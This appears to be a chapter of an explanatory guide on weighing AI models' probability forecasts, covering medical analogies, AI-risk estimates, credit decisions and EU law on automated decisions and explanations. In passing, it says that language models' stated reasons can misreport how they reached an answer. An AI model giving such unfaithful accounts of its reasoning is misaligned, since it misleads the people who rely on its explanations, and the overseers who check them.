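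### Tested accuracy and readable models

The case for relying on results alone draws on medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully understand why lithium steadies people's moods. Plausible theories have sometimes done harm. Surgeons treating breast cancer long removed far more tissue than necessary because their theory of the disease implied that this would prevent it from returning. It took trials to show that smaller operations worked as well. On this view, a hospital that rejects the most accurate diagnostic system because nobody can explain it is putting patients at risk.

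The comparison with aspirin suits diagnostic software better than it suits language models. Aspirin tablets are all the same, and trials test them at a set dose for a set condition. A language model may arrive at 8% for a strike and 8% for a power cut through quite different processes, and developers often replace their models. A track record, like a recalibration, may therefore not carry over from one version, kind of question or prompt to another.

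The opposing view is that high-stakes decisions call for models that a person can read, such as a credit scoresheet that adds two points for every missed payment. The calculation is itself the explanation of the score, which rules out the problem shown by the experiments with planted hints, that an opaque model's explanation can misreport how it reached its answer. Supporters of readable models add that they are often about as accurate as opaque ones when the data are a table of meaningful figures.

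Both sides cite a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It had learned that asthma lowered the risk. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. But a hospital that used the model to decide who could go home might have discharged some of the patients in most danger. The researchers therefore preferred a less accurate model in which they could see the weight given to asthma and change it.

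Defenders of opaque models point out that the prediction was right for patients who received the usual care, and that the mistake would have been to use it for a decision nobody had tested. A trial of the model in its intended use could have exposed the problem, but reading the model exposed it before any patient was at risk. The example also shows that a good record isn't enough if acting on the prediction changes the conditions that made it accurate.

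Nobody can read a large language model the way they can read a scoresheet. The closest the manager can get is to calculate her own estimate from a base rate and weights. She can explain every step, but her estimate isn't necessarily more accurate than the model's 8%.

### Justifying a number to other people

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reposted in October 2026 after more than two years, is about estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. They argue on political grounds that an official who restricts people's freedom because of a forecast must be able to justify the forecast to them. They say this justification has to come from the forecaster. They accept that someone who gives odds on a horse race owes nobody an explanation, because people can ignore the odds.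 They think justification matters most when a policy would harm some people more than others, as restricting the open release of AI models would.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe three ways to persuade a sceptic. A forecaster can point to similar past cases, as a car insurer does, work from a reliable theory, as astronomers partly do for asteroid impacts, or rely on personal judgment. They argue that human extinction through AI has no similar past cases and no adequate theory, which leaves only judgment. The port estimate has a stronger basis by this standard, because the port authority has records of 50 contract disputes.

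One weakness of the argument is that a government that does nothing is also relying on a belief, either that the risk is low or that it can safely wait. The people who would suffer in a disaster could demand a justification for that too. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that by the time there is concrete evidence of the risk, it may be too late to act. Their conclusion depends partly on whether restricting people needs a stronger justification than leaving them exposed to a risk. Many people would say it does, but showing that the estimates are unreliable doesn't settle that question.

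They don't extend the demand to companies and other private decision-makers, so the manager owes the public no explanation for rerouting her own firm's cargo. Even an official wouldn't necessarily need to know how a model reached its number, because she could check the facts in its explanation and use them to defend the policy. The percentage would then strengthen her case only if the model had a good record on similar questions.

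Reasons are also useful in practice, whether or not anyone has a right to them. Telling the Future argues that a single probability is hard to use, because people making decisions also need to know what would make the event more or less likely. In a September 2026 article for the Financial Times, the economist Tim Harford gives the example of a mainframe manufacturer that had carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. The forecast might have been perfectly accurate, but the firm hadn't seriously considered whether people would meet that demand with mainframes or with laptops and game consoles.

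The manager already learned some of this from her tests with the briefing. She knows to ask again if she gets news about the union's past settlements or the contract extension. She wouldn't know this from the 8% alone, even if it were perfectly calibrated.

### Repeated, one-off and imposed decisions

Suppose the firm also uses a model to predict which containers customs will delay. The firm handles hundreds of containers a day and learns each outcome within a week, so it soon has 1,000 estimates close to 10%. If the outcomes are independent, the share of those containers that were delayed will probably be within 2 percentage points of the true rate. Tested accuracy is enough here. If a readable model caught 70 of every 100 delays instead of 80, and each catch saved $500, the firm would be paying $5,000 per 100 delays for explanations it hardly needs. It should keep checking the results,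 because a new customs rule could suddenly make the old record worthless.

The strike is different because the manager has no comparable record. Few of the questions in the forecasting tournaments resemble hers. A readable model wouldn't solve this problem, because it would have just as few past disputes to learn from. The reasons give her facts to check. If the model had given 8% without any, she should have given it less weight.

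For some unprecedented events, forecasters can build a partial track record from forecasts of smaller events. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, which uses AI systems to forecast disasters caused by AI. The disasters range from the loss of £1 billion or a thousand lives to the death of a tenth of the world's population. The systems estimated a less than 5% chance of AI killing roughly a billion people by 2050. By contrast, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic recently put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

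Nobody can score either estimate yet, but people will be able to score the forecasts of smaller losses. Harford suggests that we may learn something about the larger risks from these losses. How much we can learn depends on whether large disasters have the same causes as small ones. A system could predict billion-pound losses well and still be badly wrong about extinction.

A good record isn't enough when the decision is imposed on someone else. Suppose a self-employed importer asks the firm for 60 days to pay. The model estimates a 12% chance that she will default, and the firm refuses anyone above 10%. The firm will never learn whether the people it refused would have paid, so it can't tell from its record how many good customers it turned away. Individual mistakes are also hard to see in its average results. If 20 files in 1,000 contain someone else's debts, the average barely changes,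 but up to 20 people may be refused credit because of those errors.

The importer can correct such a mistake only if she knows what information the firm used. The firm therefore owes her the real reasons, even if giving them doesn't make the model more accurate. If it cites her short trading history when the model's estimate was based on her address, she will try to fix the wrong thing.

### What European law requires

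The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about people that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect them. A firm might try to avoid this rule by buying a score from another company and making the final decision itself. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU, 2023) considered this arrangement in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency.

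A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked for details, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The German court that referred the case found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

The CJEU ruled that producing a probability score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, neither the credit agency nor the bank would have to explain the score, since the agency could say that it hadn't made the decision and the bank generally wouldn't know how the agency had calculated the score. Such a score is therefore prohibited unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has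 explicitly consented. The safeguards include the right to have a human step in and to contest the decision.

The court didn't say how much reliance on a score counts as "strongly". But the ruling makes automation bias legally important, because a score meant as advice can become the decision when staff follow it almost every time. The ruling covers scores that credit agencies produce about people, so it doesn't apply to the port estimate. The court also didn't consider a firm that gets a score from a general-purpose chatbot.

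In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU considered what an explanation must contain. A mobile operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The assessment company then gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good. The Austrian court that referred the case saw clear signs that the profile actually used had rated her as not creditworthy.

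The CJEU held that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed list of every step would be enough, and the company couldn't use the complexity of the process as an excuse. If the result it had given her differed from the one it had used, it would have to explain the difference. If it claimed trade secrecy, it would have to show the information to a regulator or court, which would decide how much she could see.

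A fluent but unfaithful explanation would fail this test, because it wouldn't describe what the company had done. If the firm forwarded the model's paragraph about the importer, it would be passing on an account it hadn't checked. The court's suggestion of telling the person how far different data would have changed the result is more promising. The firm could measure this by changing one fact at a time and repeating the question, as the manager did with the strike briefing. It might find, for example, that the estimate falls from 12% to 7% if the importer has been trading for five years instead of two.

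It isn't clear whether a court would accept such tests as a sufficient account of a language model, since the case was about conventional credit scoring. Enforcement is also difficult, because the importer can't tell whether a well-written explanation is faithful. An inaccurate one may go unnoticed unless a regulator or court investigates.

The EU's AI Act adds rules for "high-risk" systems, including many that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 14, as adopted in 2024, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias and to disregard or override the output. The article doesn't entitle the affected person to an explanation. A persuasive but unfaithful explanation would work against the article's purpose, because it would encourage the overseer to accept the output.

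Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product laws in Annex I. The Council of the European Union (2026) attributes the delay partly to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. In most cases, a system on the market by the relevant date will be covered only if its design later changes significantly.

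Article 86, the *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, covers decisions based on the output of most Annex III systems. A person has this right if the decision affects them significantly and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The firm must then give them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The decision doesn't have to be fully automated, so the right can also apply when an employee weighs the model's estimate against other evidence.

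The July amendments did not change when Article 86 takes effect, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and it is unclear whether anyone can use the right to an explanation before then. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, has published an argument that Article 86 may have limited practical effect, partly because the GDPR already provides a similar right.

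Article 86 is also less clear about how much a firm must explain about the number itself. The firm could truthfully tell the importer that a model put her risk at 12% and that it refuses anyone above 10%, but this would describe the model's role without giving the reasons for the 12%. The European consumer organisation BEUC says in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively, which the importer could hardly do with two percentages. If the firm instead presented the model's made-up reasons as the main elements of its decision, the explanation would be false, and it is hard to see how it could then be "meaningful".

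### What to record

The manager may have to defend her decision months later, when the model is no longer available and she has forgotten what she thought at the time. A short record is enough:

| Item | Entry for the port |
|---|---|
| Question | The precise wording, with the dates 12 to 18 October 2026 and the port authority's notices as the test |
| Model | Name and version, date, full prompt, and whether web search was on |
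| Her own estimate, before seeing the model's | 30% |
| Model's estimate | 8%, from five runs of 7% to 9%; the reversed question implied 22% |
| Evidence she opened | The article on the talks, which nobody had confirmed; the port authority's record of 10 strikes in 50 disputes, including 6 in 15 with a ballot |
| Decision | Final estimate 22.75%, threshold 20%, rerouted for $20,000 |
| Outcome | To be completed after 18 October |

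She should fill in everything except the outcome on the same day, because if the port closes, she may later remember her 30% as 40%. She should list only the sources she opened, since listing everything the model cited would overstate how much she checked. The model's explanation is worth saving too, but she should write her own reasons in a separate note, because they led her to act.

The record also helps the owners judge her decision fairly. Rerouting wasn't necessarily a mistake just because the terminal stayed open, so they should ask whether her estimate was reasonable given what she could have known that day. Over many decisions, they can compare her estimates and the model's with the outcomes, including the times the firm rerouted the ship.

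For decisions about people, the firm should also record which personal data it gave the model and how the estimate changed when it varied those data, so that it can answer a request for an explanation. The employees' own estimates help show how much the firm relies on the model. If employees initially disagreed with the model in 100 cases and deferred to it in 95, the firm would struggle to argue that it doesn't draw strongly on the model's scores. Because these records contain personal data, the firm needs to decide who can see them and when to delete them.
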